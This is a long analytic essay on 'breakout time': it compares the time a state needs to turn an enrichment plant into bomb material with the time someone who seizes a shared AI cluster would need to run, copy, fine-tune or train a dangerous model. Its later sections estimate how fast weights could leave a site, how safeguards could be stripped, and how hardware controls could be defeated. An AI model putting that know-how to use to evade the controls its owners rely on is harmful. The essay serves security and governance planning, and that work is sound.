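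Marvin Miller, whose account of centrifuge plants Cochran quotes, identified three ways to misuse the technology. Operators of an inspected plant could secretly make highly enriched uranium, or more low-enriched uranium than they declare. A state could also build a hidden plant, or openly take over a declared plant and change what it produces.

Inspectors have a good chance of detecting highly enriched uranium made secretly in a declared plant. Since 1995 they have taken samples from surfaces near the centrifuges, and analysis of tiny particles in these samples can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. But Miller noted that the inspection procedures of his time could not detect a plant making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declared. The surplus could feed a hidden plant, which would then need fewer centrifuges. Hidden plants are also hard to find. Miller estimated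 that one with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would take up about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. It would also release little uranium, because centrifuges run under vacuum and a leak mostly draws air in.

The design of centrifuges matters most in an open takeover, which needs no such concealment. When an enrichment plant changes its output, it takes time to settle at the new level. Engineers call this the equilibrium time. Miller put it at hours for a centrifuge plant making low-enriched uranium, and at months for gaseous diffusion, an older method that forces the gas through porous barriers, because a diffusion plant contains far more uranium. A government that seized a diffusion plant would have waited a long time for its first weapon-grade uranium, but with centrifuges that delay almost disappears.

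Glaser's simulations suggest that a whole cascade takes somewhat longer than "hours" to settle after a change in its feed. A single early-model centrifuge settled in about an hour, a cascade of 164 took 24 to 48 hours, and a cascade making the final pass to weapon grade took about four days. These delays are short compared with the months a modest-sized plant needs to make a bomb's worth from low-enriched uranium. But if the plant starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, a few days of settling could double a four-day breakout estimate.

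Re-piping could take much longer, perhaps several months, and the amount needed depends on the plant. Miller wrote that Urenco's plants consist of many independent cascades, so the product of one can become the feed of another. He also wrote that operators of Russian-designed plants can change the enrichment level from the control room. Passing uranium repeatedly through unaltered cascades requires no re-piping, so Glaser considers this method a serious concern once a plant has enriched uranium in stock. He concludes that the civilian industry should keep as little enriched uranium as possible as gas.

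Commercial plants are so large that even a small stock of enriched uranium may be enough for a breakout within days. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, considered a plant with a capacity of 4 million units a year, about 750 times that of the plant in the table. If its operators suitably reconfigured one-eighth of it, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapon-usable uranium a month, or one about every two days. The calculation assumes that the operators start with the 5 percent enriched uranium from ten days of earlier production, and that the rest of the plant keeps making more.

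The IAEA's conversion time of 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium is reasonable for a state that has to use a small plant. But a government that seized a shared commercial plant like Urenco's could produce its first bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within days of reconfiguring the plant. Its partners would have only as long as the reconfiguration took, which would depend on the piping, whether the staff cooperated and whether the owners had designed the centrifuges to fail if the plant was seized.

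### The months it takes to build the weapon

A government with enough weapon-grade uranium still has to build a bomb, a step analysts call weaponisation. American estimates for Iran assume an implosion design, in which a shell of conventional explosive compresses a metal core evenly and very quickly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. To build one, the state has to turn its uranium gas into metal, shape the core and make a detonation system that fires the shell with great precision.

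American officials thought in 2015 that weaponisation would take Iran about a year, and a State Department official gave the same figure in April 2022. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions. The Congressional Research Service notes that IAEA reports indicate Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system, and that it may lack experience in producing uranium metal. The American estimates are for a testable device, so a missile warhead would presumably take longer.

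A state can enrich uranium and work on the weapon at the same time, so the total time to a first bomb can be shorter than the breakout time plus these months. In 2015 each task would have taken Iran about a year, and American intelligence put the total at about a year too. When breakout time later fell to a week, the total would have stayed at about a year if weaponisation still took that long and Iran had not yet begun it.

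But it did make Iran harder to stop. With a one-year breakout time, the uranium would have spent that year in centrifuges at plants whose locations other governments knew. Once breakout time fell to a week, Iran could have moved a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium out of the plant within a couple of weeks, and then worked on it anywhere. Such quantities are easy to move; according to the Arms Control Association, Iran kept nearly all its 60 percent uranium in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. A military strike is much less effective against a few canisters in an unknown workshop than against a large enrichment hall.

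Other governments can stop the enrichment only if they detect it early enough. The time they have to detect it, called the response window, is the breakout time minus the response time, which runs from detection until a countermeasure takes effect. In June 2025, eight days passed between Israel's first strikes and the American strike on Fordow, which is longer than Nephew's estimate of Fordow's breakout time. According to the Washington Institute, only an American bomber could carry the bomb that seemed most likely to reach Fordow's centrifuge halls. The United States was not responding to a known rush to build a bomb, and might have moved faster if it had been. But it already had bombers and plans for this target, and a response that had to start from nothing would probably take longer.

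After the uranium has left the plant, the months that weaponisation takes help other governments only if they can find the work and are willing to interrupt it. American intelligence officials have been confident that they could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon, as a spokesperson said in August 2024. Their 2024 annual threat assessment said that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device, but later assessments of the programme omitted that sentence. The omission does not prove that Iran had started, but it makes it less safe to assume that the whole year of work still lay ahead.

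A government that seized a commercial enrichment plant without having done any weapon work would probably need several months before its first test. Its former partners could use that time to bargain, impose sanctions or attack, but by the end of it the plant could have made enough uranium for dozens of bombs. If the government had secretly designed and tested the non-nuclear parts beforehand, as the IAEA's conversion times assume, only one to three weeks of work on the core and final assembly would remain. The partners cannot count on having months unless they have good evidence, before the seizure, that nobody in the host state has been preparing a weapon.

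## What breakout time means for an AI cluster

Breakout time for an AI cluster is the time from its seizure until a dangerous model is running under the seizer's control. The other owners could hardly miss a seizure, whereas nuclear breakout starts with a decision that a government makes in private. Nuclear breakout ends with a quantity of material that inspectors could weigh, but governments have not agreed what makes a model dangerous, so nobody can say exactly when breakout ends for an AI cluster.

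### A finish without an agreed threshold

Nuclear breakout time is usually the time needed to obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material. Anyone who prefers a lower threshold, as Cochran does, can recalculate breakout time with the same formula. Proposals for limiting AI, however, differ even on what to measure.

Some proposals set limits on computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty with limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. It would cover clusters with the capacity of 16 or more H100 chips.

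Other definitions describe what a model could do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

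Computation is easier to count, but it is a poor guide to when a seized cluster becomes dangerous. If each chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. The larger Llama 3 models took more computation than that and are no longer near the frontier. But someone who seized the site and found the finished weights of a dangerous model there would not need to train anything.

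In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts training computation as a warning sign but not as a measure of capability. More efficient algorithms produce more capability from the same computation, and a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer before it answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists translating policy goals into technical rules on models, data and code as an unsolved problem.

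AI breakout may not have a single endpoint. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that the strategic value of AI instead rises gradually with performance. The owners of a shared cluster could therefore agree in advance on a list of tests, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. Each test would have its own breakout time. The same cluster might be hours away from one dangerous ability and months away from another, so a figure for AI breakout time means little without a description of the resulting model.

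### Seizure, covert misuse and breakout from a pause

Discussions of AI breakout often conflate three situations that differ in how other states learn of the violation. Nuclear analysts already separate similar cases. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, written for designers of new reactors and fuel plants, distinguishes among concealed misuse of a declared facility, overt misuse of a declared facility, and work at a clandestine facility.

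| AI case | Closest nuclear case | Starting event | Finishing event | How other states find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of a shared cluster | Open takeover of a declared plant | The takeover | A dangerous model runs under the seizer's control | Almost at once, because the seizer shuts them out |
| Covert misuse of a shared cluster | Concealed production in a declared plant | The first forbidden job | A dangerous model runs, or its weights leave the site | Through monitoring or informants, if at all |
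| Breakout from a pause | Work at a hidden plant | The first secret step past the agreed limit | A model crosses a danger line or overtakes the rivals' best | Through inspection or intelligence |

The other owners detect a seizure almost immediately, because they lose their remote connections and their staff lose access to the building. The closest nuclear counterpart is therefore the open takeover of an enrichment plant, whereas the IAEA wrote its timeliness goals for hidden diversion.

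After a seizure, the difficulty is responding in time. If breakout takes five days and the owners need eight days to make a countermeasure work, the response window is minus three days. The owners would have to detect the seizure three days before it happened to stop the seizer.

The start of a seizure may be less clear when a faction carries it out. Its members may already guard the site and hold the administrators' passwords, and the other owners might at first mistake a lost connection for a technical fault. This confusion would probably hide the seizure for hours, whereas a diversion of nuclear material can stay hidden for months. The Generation IV International Forum's list of threats doesn't clearly cover this case. It describes overt misuse as an act of a host state, and the threats it lists from groups within a state are theft of material and sabotage of a plant, not taking over a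 plant and running it.

A seizure can also follow covert misuse. People inside the facility could work out how to remove the access controls, or copy the weights, while everything still appeared normal. Part of the breakout would then be complete before the other owners lost their connection.

Covert misuse is hard to see because a forbidden job can hide among a cluster's other work. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study chips with built-in components that prove how they are being used or block forbidden uses. They estimate that breaking rules on fine-tuning or use would require tampering with only a few such chips, and that taking a powerful model out of the protected system might require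 tampering with only one. Daley warns that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model.

In a breakout from a pause, a state that has promised its rivals to stop at some level of capability secretly goes further, probably at its own facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a state might spend billions of dollars on the forbidden project and billions more on defeating inspection. The point at which the breakout is complete can also depend on the rivals. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) places it at the moment when the secret programme overtakes its rivals' frozen frontier.

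Some of the longest periods in the AI literature come from this setting. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) asks how much notice a state should have to give before it leaves an agreement. Its test case is a country outside the agreement that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The notice period should give members at least enough time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest that a frontier facility has been completed so far is about four months.

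The months of construction do not delay anyone who seizes a working cluster. Even under a pause, that delay may shrink over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that violations will become easier as factories make more and better chips and as algorithms improve. A limit that keeps a state a year away from a dangerous model today would later keep it less than a year away, unless the parties tightened it.

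### Seconds, hours or months

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applied the term "breakout time" to AI during the attacks on Iran in June 2025. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he supports an international AI inspectorate with access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. But he observes that the IAEA arguably had both in Iran and that hardly anyone doubted its main findings, yet the country was being bombed anyway. Inspectors can establish facts that everyone accepts without settling what to do about a government that refuses to follow the rules.

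Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. In AI, he thinks it may be feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top hundred or thousand. It might also be very difficult to tell whether a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing an effort to automate AI research.

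That example explains why Brundage's shortest figures are so short. He writes that "some very specific but important change" could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. He considers this plausible but not self-evident, adds that the most dangerous activities may take months or more, and concludes, "We just don't know yet." Seconds to months is a factor of about a million, so this is more a statement of ignorance than an estimate. The low end also measures something narrower than a cluster's breakout time. An administrator could disable a safety feature in seconds, but whoever seized the cluster would still need a capable model running without it.

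Aarne and Petrie give a reason to doubt the very short figures, at least where the violator seeks a decisive advantage. They consider a state that breaks an AI agreement while other states check compliance almost in real time. The others can abandon the agreement as soon as they notice, so the violator gains little from going first unless it can do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage very quickly, "perhaps in a matter of hours". In April 2025 they did not find such a rapid outcome particularly plausible.

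The hours they give cover more than breakout time, because the violator must also use the model to do the damage. Models have also improved a great deal since they wrote. Their argument also relies on rivals who can immediately resume their own AI development, but the minority partners in a shared cluster may have put their money into the facility they have just lost and have little of their own to restart.

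### Keeping danger years away

A proposal from September 2026 would design an entire AI pause around breakout time, on the model of the 2015 Iran deal. According to the proposal, any pause needs a ceiling on what AI systems may do. Governments could set the ceiling at today's frontier or just below the level they consider dangerous, or they could limit chips and training computation. Systems below a ceiling can be harmless in themselves and still be a dangerous starting point. The proposal therefore focuses on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted systems to dangerous ones.

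The next premise is that current models help researchers build their successors. If so, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A ceiling at 80 percent would then leave less than half the warning time of a ceiling at 60 percent, and that might be too little for inspectors to notice a violator before it reached the dangerous capability.

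The author would therefore keep the world at least two to three years away from a system that can improve AI entirely by itself or that enables biological attacks on people. The author thinks slow-moving institutions need about a year to react. The rest is a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. If an estimated three years turns out to be one, institutions still have time to react, which they would not if an estimated one year turned out to be four months.

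The Iran deal limited both uranium stocks and centrifuges. This plan likewise has two main limits, one on how capable a model anyone may keep and one on how many chips any one organisation may hold. A strong model with few chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice as many. Regulators would have to keep adjusting both limits, and would lower one of them if somebody leaked a more efficient training method or published the weights of a model above the capability limit.

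By the author's figures, the world has already passed the ceiling. The author believes self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current rate, and so suggests destroying the weights of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. But models whose weights anyone can download are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. Deleting the leading models would therefore leave the world about 18 to 32 months from self-improving AI, and only part of that range meets the two-year minimum. Strict limits on chips would have to make up any shortfall.

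The main objection, which appears in the proposal, is that AI progress speeds itself up and has no physical measure like kilograms of enriched uranium. Enrichment also speeds up, but its acceleration can be calculated in advance from the formula for separative work. No comparable formula turns a model's current abilities into the time a team would need to reach the next level. A large margin is sensible given that uncertainty, but it has to be larger than the likely error. Nobody has measured that error, so the factor of three in the proposal's example is a guess.

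Even if governments never adopt such a pause, its central premise applies to a shared cluster. A short fine-tuning run could turn a cluster's best model from harmless to harmful, just as most of the enrichment work for a bomb is already done once a plant is full of reactor fuel. The owners therefore need to consider what someone who seized the cluster could make from its models, as well as what those models can do now.

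### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. Critics of the comparison think it misleads policymakers. AI Frontiers argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports from a workshop that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies drive most AI research.

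AI Frontiers' most important objection is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive without one of these materials, so the countries that control them can refuse to supply them. Chips come closest, but AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China, predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up, and notes that better algorithms can replace some of the computing power. It recommends international standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications, as better models than the IAEA.

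Brundage draws the opposite conclusion from the chip industry. He thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Daley adds that a large training cluster is an industrial installation with thousands of chips and conspicuous power and cooling needs. But he limits the comparison to methods. AI inspectors can learn from arms control how to ask what they can observe and how soon. Arms control may offer less guidance on why states would accept limits, because some nuclear agreements rest on both sides' vulnerability, and a lead in AI might be permanent.

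Most of this argument is about whether governments can stop advanced AI from spreading. The owners of a shared cluster have a narrower problem because they know where the cluster is, how many chips it contains and how much electricity it uses. Smuggling and rival manufacturers therefore matter much less to them. Brundage's reply is strong here, since the number of chips limits how fast whoever seizes the cluster can train a new model or how many copies of an existing one they can run.

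The objection about access is stronger for model weights. Inspectors can detect that a state has taken uranium from a store by measuring what is left, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so they can't detect the copy by counting. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. If a seizer copies the weights to another site with suitable chips, the model would keep running there, though perhaps on a smaller scale, even if the other owners cut the power to the original cluster.

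## How quickly a seized cluster could run, alter or train a dangerous model

Misusing a seized cluster could take anything from minutes to years, depending on the use. Running a finished model is quickest and training a new frontier model is slowest. Copying the weights to another site, fine-tuning the model and training it further with reinforcement learning fall in between. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model is updated to make successful behaviour more likely.

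### Running a model that is already on the site

A model can run once its weights are in the chips' memory. If the cluster was answering users' questions when it was seized, the weights are already there, and a cooperative administrator could give the model new work within minutes. Otherwise somebody has to load them from storage, which is also quick with good software. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's methods for restarting a training run on about 98,000 chips. Restarting the whole run takes up to ten minutes, including loading its saved state. Running a model requires much less coordination between chips than training one, so a crew that knows the system should need no more than ten minutes.

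Gaining access to the cluster and the model's weights is a bigger obstacle than loading the model. The seizer needs administrators' passwords and, if the owners encrypted the weights, the decryption keys. If the administrators refuse to help, the seizer could lose days while new staff reset accounts and learn the software. If the owners have split the keys among themselves, the seizer may never be able to read the weights. With the right people and keys, the seizer could probably run the model within minutes to hours. This estimate is based on how quickly operators restart their own systems, since nobody seems to have seized a frontier cluster.

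Whoever seizes the cluster may also need to remove safeguards. Some are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and an administrator can switch these off. Others are part of the model, which learned during training to refuse certain requests, and removing them requires changing the model's weights.

The number of copies a cluster can run depends mostly on memory. Few developers of leading closed models publish their models' sizes, but the Chinese company Meituan has published the size of LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. At one byte each, the weights take up 1.6 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips could just hold the weights, and 32 chips, or four standard machines, would leave room for the text the model is working on. At 32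 chips per copy, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 3,100 copies.

Each copy can work on many tasks at once, because the chips process requests in batches. If every copy handled 50 tasks, the cluster would be working on more than 150,000. Fifty is an assumption, and each copy could handle fewer tasks involving long documents, which use more memory. A model ten times as large would cut the number of copies to about 310, which would still give a group a large workforce on the day it seized the cluster.

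Cutting the electricity would reduce the number of copies of the model that could run, but might not stop them all. The research institute Epoch AI assumes a maximum of 700 watts for each H100, multiplied by 2.03 for other computer hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses. That comes to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, or 170 megawatts for 100,000 chips. One copy running on 32 chips would need only about 55 kilowatts, so ten megawatts from backup generators could keep about 180 copies running until the fuel ran out.

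Hardware failures would hardly matter either. On a training job with about 32,000 chips, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a copy of the model running on four servers would average more than three months between interruptions, and its failure would not stop the other copies.

### Copying the weights to another site

Copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. LongCat's 1.6 terabytes would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second, 21 minutes at ten gigabits and two minutes at 100 gigabits. The owners might have limited how fast data can leave the building, which would slow a thief working over the network but have less effect on someone who controls the building and can carry out the drives.

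The seizer again needs readable weights, and suitable chips wherever the model will run, though far fewer than for training. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, a very large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. The Huawei site's capacity is equivalent to about 78,000 H100s, enough to run roughly two thousand copies of a model like LongCat if the site's memory is in proportion to its computing capacity. A few racks in an ordinary data centre could run one or two copies.

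Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the leak or theft of a powerful model's weights may significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond. If the seizer has the keys and a fast connection, the owners of a shared cluster may have less than an hour to stop a copy of the weights from leaving the site.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For anything that involves training, a simple formula gives the computing time:

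training time = total computation / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations the run requires. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend time moving data and waiting for one another. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

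Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose a fine-tuning run needs 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The whole cluster could finish it in about eight minutes, and 1,000 chips in 14 hours. Small jobs need very little hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on an industry speed test, compares AMD and Nvidia chips that fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model in groups of eight.

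Most of the delay comes from human work. Somebody has to choose or produce the training examples, run the training and check that the altered model does what the seizer wants without getting worse at everything else. This work could take hours to a few days if the examples and working software are ready on the first day, but would probably take weeks if the seizer starts with neither.

Reinforcement learning usually takes longer. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts, and chips may sit idle while the longest attempts finish. The model also has to learn from one round before it can make better attempts in the next, so adding chips shortens the work only up to a point. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would take 100,000 H100s about two weeks at 40 percent utilisation and about two months at 10 percent.

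Even well-resourced companies find this stage slow. When Epoch AI considered why OpenAI did not do more of this later training on its large GPT-4.5 model, it concluded that expanding the work takes a lot of experimentation, as well as high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. Someone who seized the owners' practice tasks and scoring programs along with the cluster would save much of that time, provided the forbidden skill was close to what those tasks already taught. For example, teaching a model to write better attack software might need few new tasks if the owners had trained it to find software flaws. A skill with no reliable automatic score would be much harder to train.

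The timetable of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, offers a rough comparison. One commentator's page, *GPT 6*, estimates that the main training run ended around July 2026. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. That would leave one to two months for the later stages, although the July date is a guess and the stages may have overlapped. Further reinforcement learning could therefore take anywhere from days to two months, but it would take only days if the run were short and everything were already prepared.

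### Training a new model from scratch

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and 95 days to train. It puts the largest known training run, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table applies the formula to these runs and two others, still assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| Size of run | Operations | 100,000 H100s | One million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 3 hours |
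| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 days | 14 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 14.5 days |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | Two years | Ten weeks |

Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chip time provides a check on the Grok 4 result. It is 246 million H100-hours, which would take 100,000 chips about 103 days. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, each chip must have averaged about 56 percent of the peak speed assumed here, instead of 40 percent. Both estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI, so a gap of this size is unsurprising.

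Newer chips are faster. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that Nvidia reached 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second with 12,288 of its GB300 chips. At that speed, a training run as large as GPT-4's would take about 18 days, using an eighth as many chips as the table's smaller cluster. Nvidia kept 98.2 percent of the ideal speed-up when it tripled the number of chips from 4,096. These are Nvidia's own results with its own model, and someone who seized a cluster would be unlikely to match them in the first week.

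The million-chip column also describes real sites. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Colossus 2 cluster's capacity at the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. By the formula, the cluster could complete a GPT-4-sized run in about half a day and a Grok 4-sized run in 13 days. The previous record-holders were much smaller. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or one every 31 hours. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The time the largest site needs for a run of fixed size has therefore halved every seven months.

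These calculations assume that one run uses the whole site. Three companies use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that operators can divide a data centre between many jobs and users. Whoever seized the site could remove all other users, but would then have to make the separate parts work together on a single run.

There seems to be no firm public estimate of the computation used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. When a company reveals too little, Epoch AI can infer the computation from a model's test scores, but this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked on models with known totals. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The last row of the table applies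 one year of that growth to Grok 4 to illustrate what a 2026 frontier model might require.

Larger clusters have not made frontier training much shorter, because developers use the extra capacity to train larger models. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took 95 days to train, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100, Meta's Llama 3.1 89 and xAI's Grok 3 90, although Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. Someone who seized a frontier cluster to train a model better than the owners' best would probably need about as long as the owners did for the computing alone.

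### Failures, restarts and the people who fix them

The training times in the table leave out interruptions. In ordinary large-scale training all the chips work in step, so when one fails, they all stop and go back to the last saved state. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a typical commercial AI chip runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours (at least nine years) between failures. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore have a chip failure about every hour, in addition to failures in memory, network cables, storage drives and software.

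Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each restart can take up to ten minutes, leaving as few as eight of those 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. They redesigned the system to restart only the group of chips containing the fault while the rest continue, which raised the share to 80 percent. If the formula's 40 percent utilisation applies only while the chips are training, the GPT-4-sized run would take 7 days with the new design and 13 with the old one. The Grok 4-sized run would take about six months with the new design and eleven with the old one.

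Saving progress often enough would also be difficult. *FFTrainer* reports that large runs typically save only every 30 minutes because the files are big. With a failure every 18 minutes, a run on that schedule would often fail before its next save and have to repeat the work done since the last one.

The tenfold speed-up from a million chips is therefore an upper limit. Colossus 2 contains about 550,000 physical chips, each more powerful than an H100. If they failed at Meta's rate, one would fail about every three minutes, and a run that needed ten minutes to restart would make almost no progress. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such runs going by giving several groups of chips overlapping shares of the data. In simulations with up to 600,000 chips, this method cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with duplicating the work, but it still needed two to three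 times as much computation. Whoever seized the cluster could use a smaller block of chips instead. Meta's 32,000-chip job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training, but at that size a GPT-4-sized run takes 18 days and a Grok 4-sized run well over a year.

Software written for a particular cluster can greatly shorten restart times. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which setting up the connections between 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds. Meta's customised software connected 98,000 chips in about 200 seconds. Someone who seized the chips but had to replace the owners' software would lose years of engineering work.

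Expert staff matter most when automatic tools fail. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test its diagnostic program, which identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time. But some faults corrupt calculations without stopping the machine. Meta traced 37 interruptions on its 32,000-chip job to seven servers with numerical faults, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights had suddenly jumped to enormous values. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held those weights. A crew that missed such a fault could spend weeks training a damaged model.

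Designing a new frontier model also takes research before the main run begins. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who considers experiments essential before a company commits a lot of computing power to a long run. The article adds that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals even though xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model, possibly because it lacked their improvements in method. Seizing the chips does not by itself provide those improvements, but the owners may have left their code, data and experimental results on site.

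LongCat-2.0 suggests that a capable team can train a competitive model without one of the largest clusters. Meituan trained it on just over 50,000 Chinese chips, and it beat GPT-5.5 on two programming tests but trailed it by a wide margin on some others. These results were hard to verify because outsiders could not download the model when The Decoder reported them. Meituan's team had also existed since 2023, and whoever seized a cluster would need to bring in or take over similar experience.

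### When "days" is right

The claim that AI misuse takes days is correct, or even an overestimate, if the cluster holds the usable weights of a dangerous model. The seizer must also have the keys, a few willing administrators, some electrical power and working software. The model could then be running within hours, and fine-tuning it might add a few days. A host government that guards the cluster and employs its operators could meet all these conditions, and a faction might too.

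If any of the conditions is missing, the estimated time can be much longer. Without the keys, the seizer cannot use the owners' model and might have to train another. If the administrators leave, running a model becomes slower and a long training run may become impossible. The owners would gain little from destroying most of the chips or cutting off most of the power, because one copy of the model needs only a few dozen chips.

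Training a model from scratch can also take only days if whoever seizes the cluster settles for older capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they considered near the frontier in 2025, each took 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could train either one in less than a day and a half, but anyone can already download both without seizing a cluster. Because training methods keep improving, a six-day run in 2027 should produce a better model than a six-day run today, though that model would probably still trail the best of 2027.

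Training a new frontier model on a modest cluster would take far longer than days. A site with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity would need about six months for a training run the size of Grok 4's and two and a half years for one five times as large, assuming no failures. The other owners would then have at least as much time to respond as in most nuclear cases, provided the seizer could not get a finished model elsewhere.

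The final table compares these times with the IAEA's conversion times. The comparison is fairest for a seizer who has prepared in advance, because the conversion times also assume that the state has prepared. Neither set includes the time it takes to do harm. The AI ranges are rough estimates that assume cooperative staff, enough power, working software and, where the use requires them, readable weights.

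| Use of the seized cluster | Time for a prepared seizer | What could make it much longer | Nearest nuclear conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model already on the site | Minutes to hours | Missing keys or uncooperative administrators | None as short; the shortest is 7–10 days, for plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal |
| Copying the weights elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Missing keys, or no suitable chips at the destination | None as short |
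| Fine-tuning | Hours to a few days | No suitable examples or tests | Slightly shorter than 7–10 days, for metal |
| Further reinforcement learning | Days to two months | No suitable tasks or scoring programs | 1–3 weeks for pure compounds, or 1–3 months for irradiated fuel |
| Training a GPT-4-sized model on 100,000 H100s | 6–13 days | Frequent failures, or missing code and data | 7–10 days for metal, or 1–3 weeks for pure compounds |
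| Training a Grok 4-sized model on 100,000 H100s | 5–11 months | Loss of expert staff or power | 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium |
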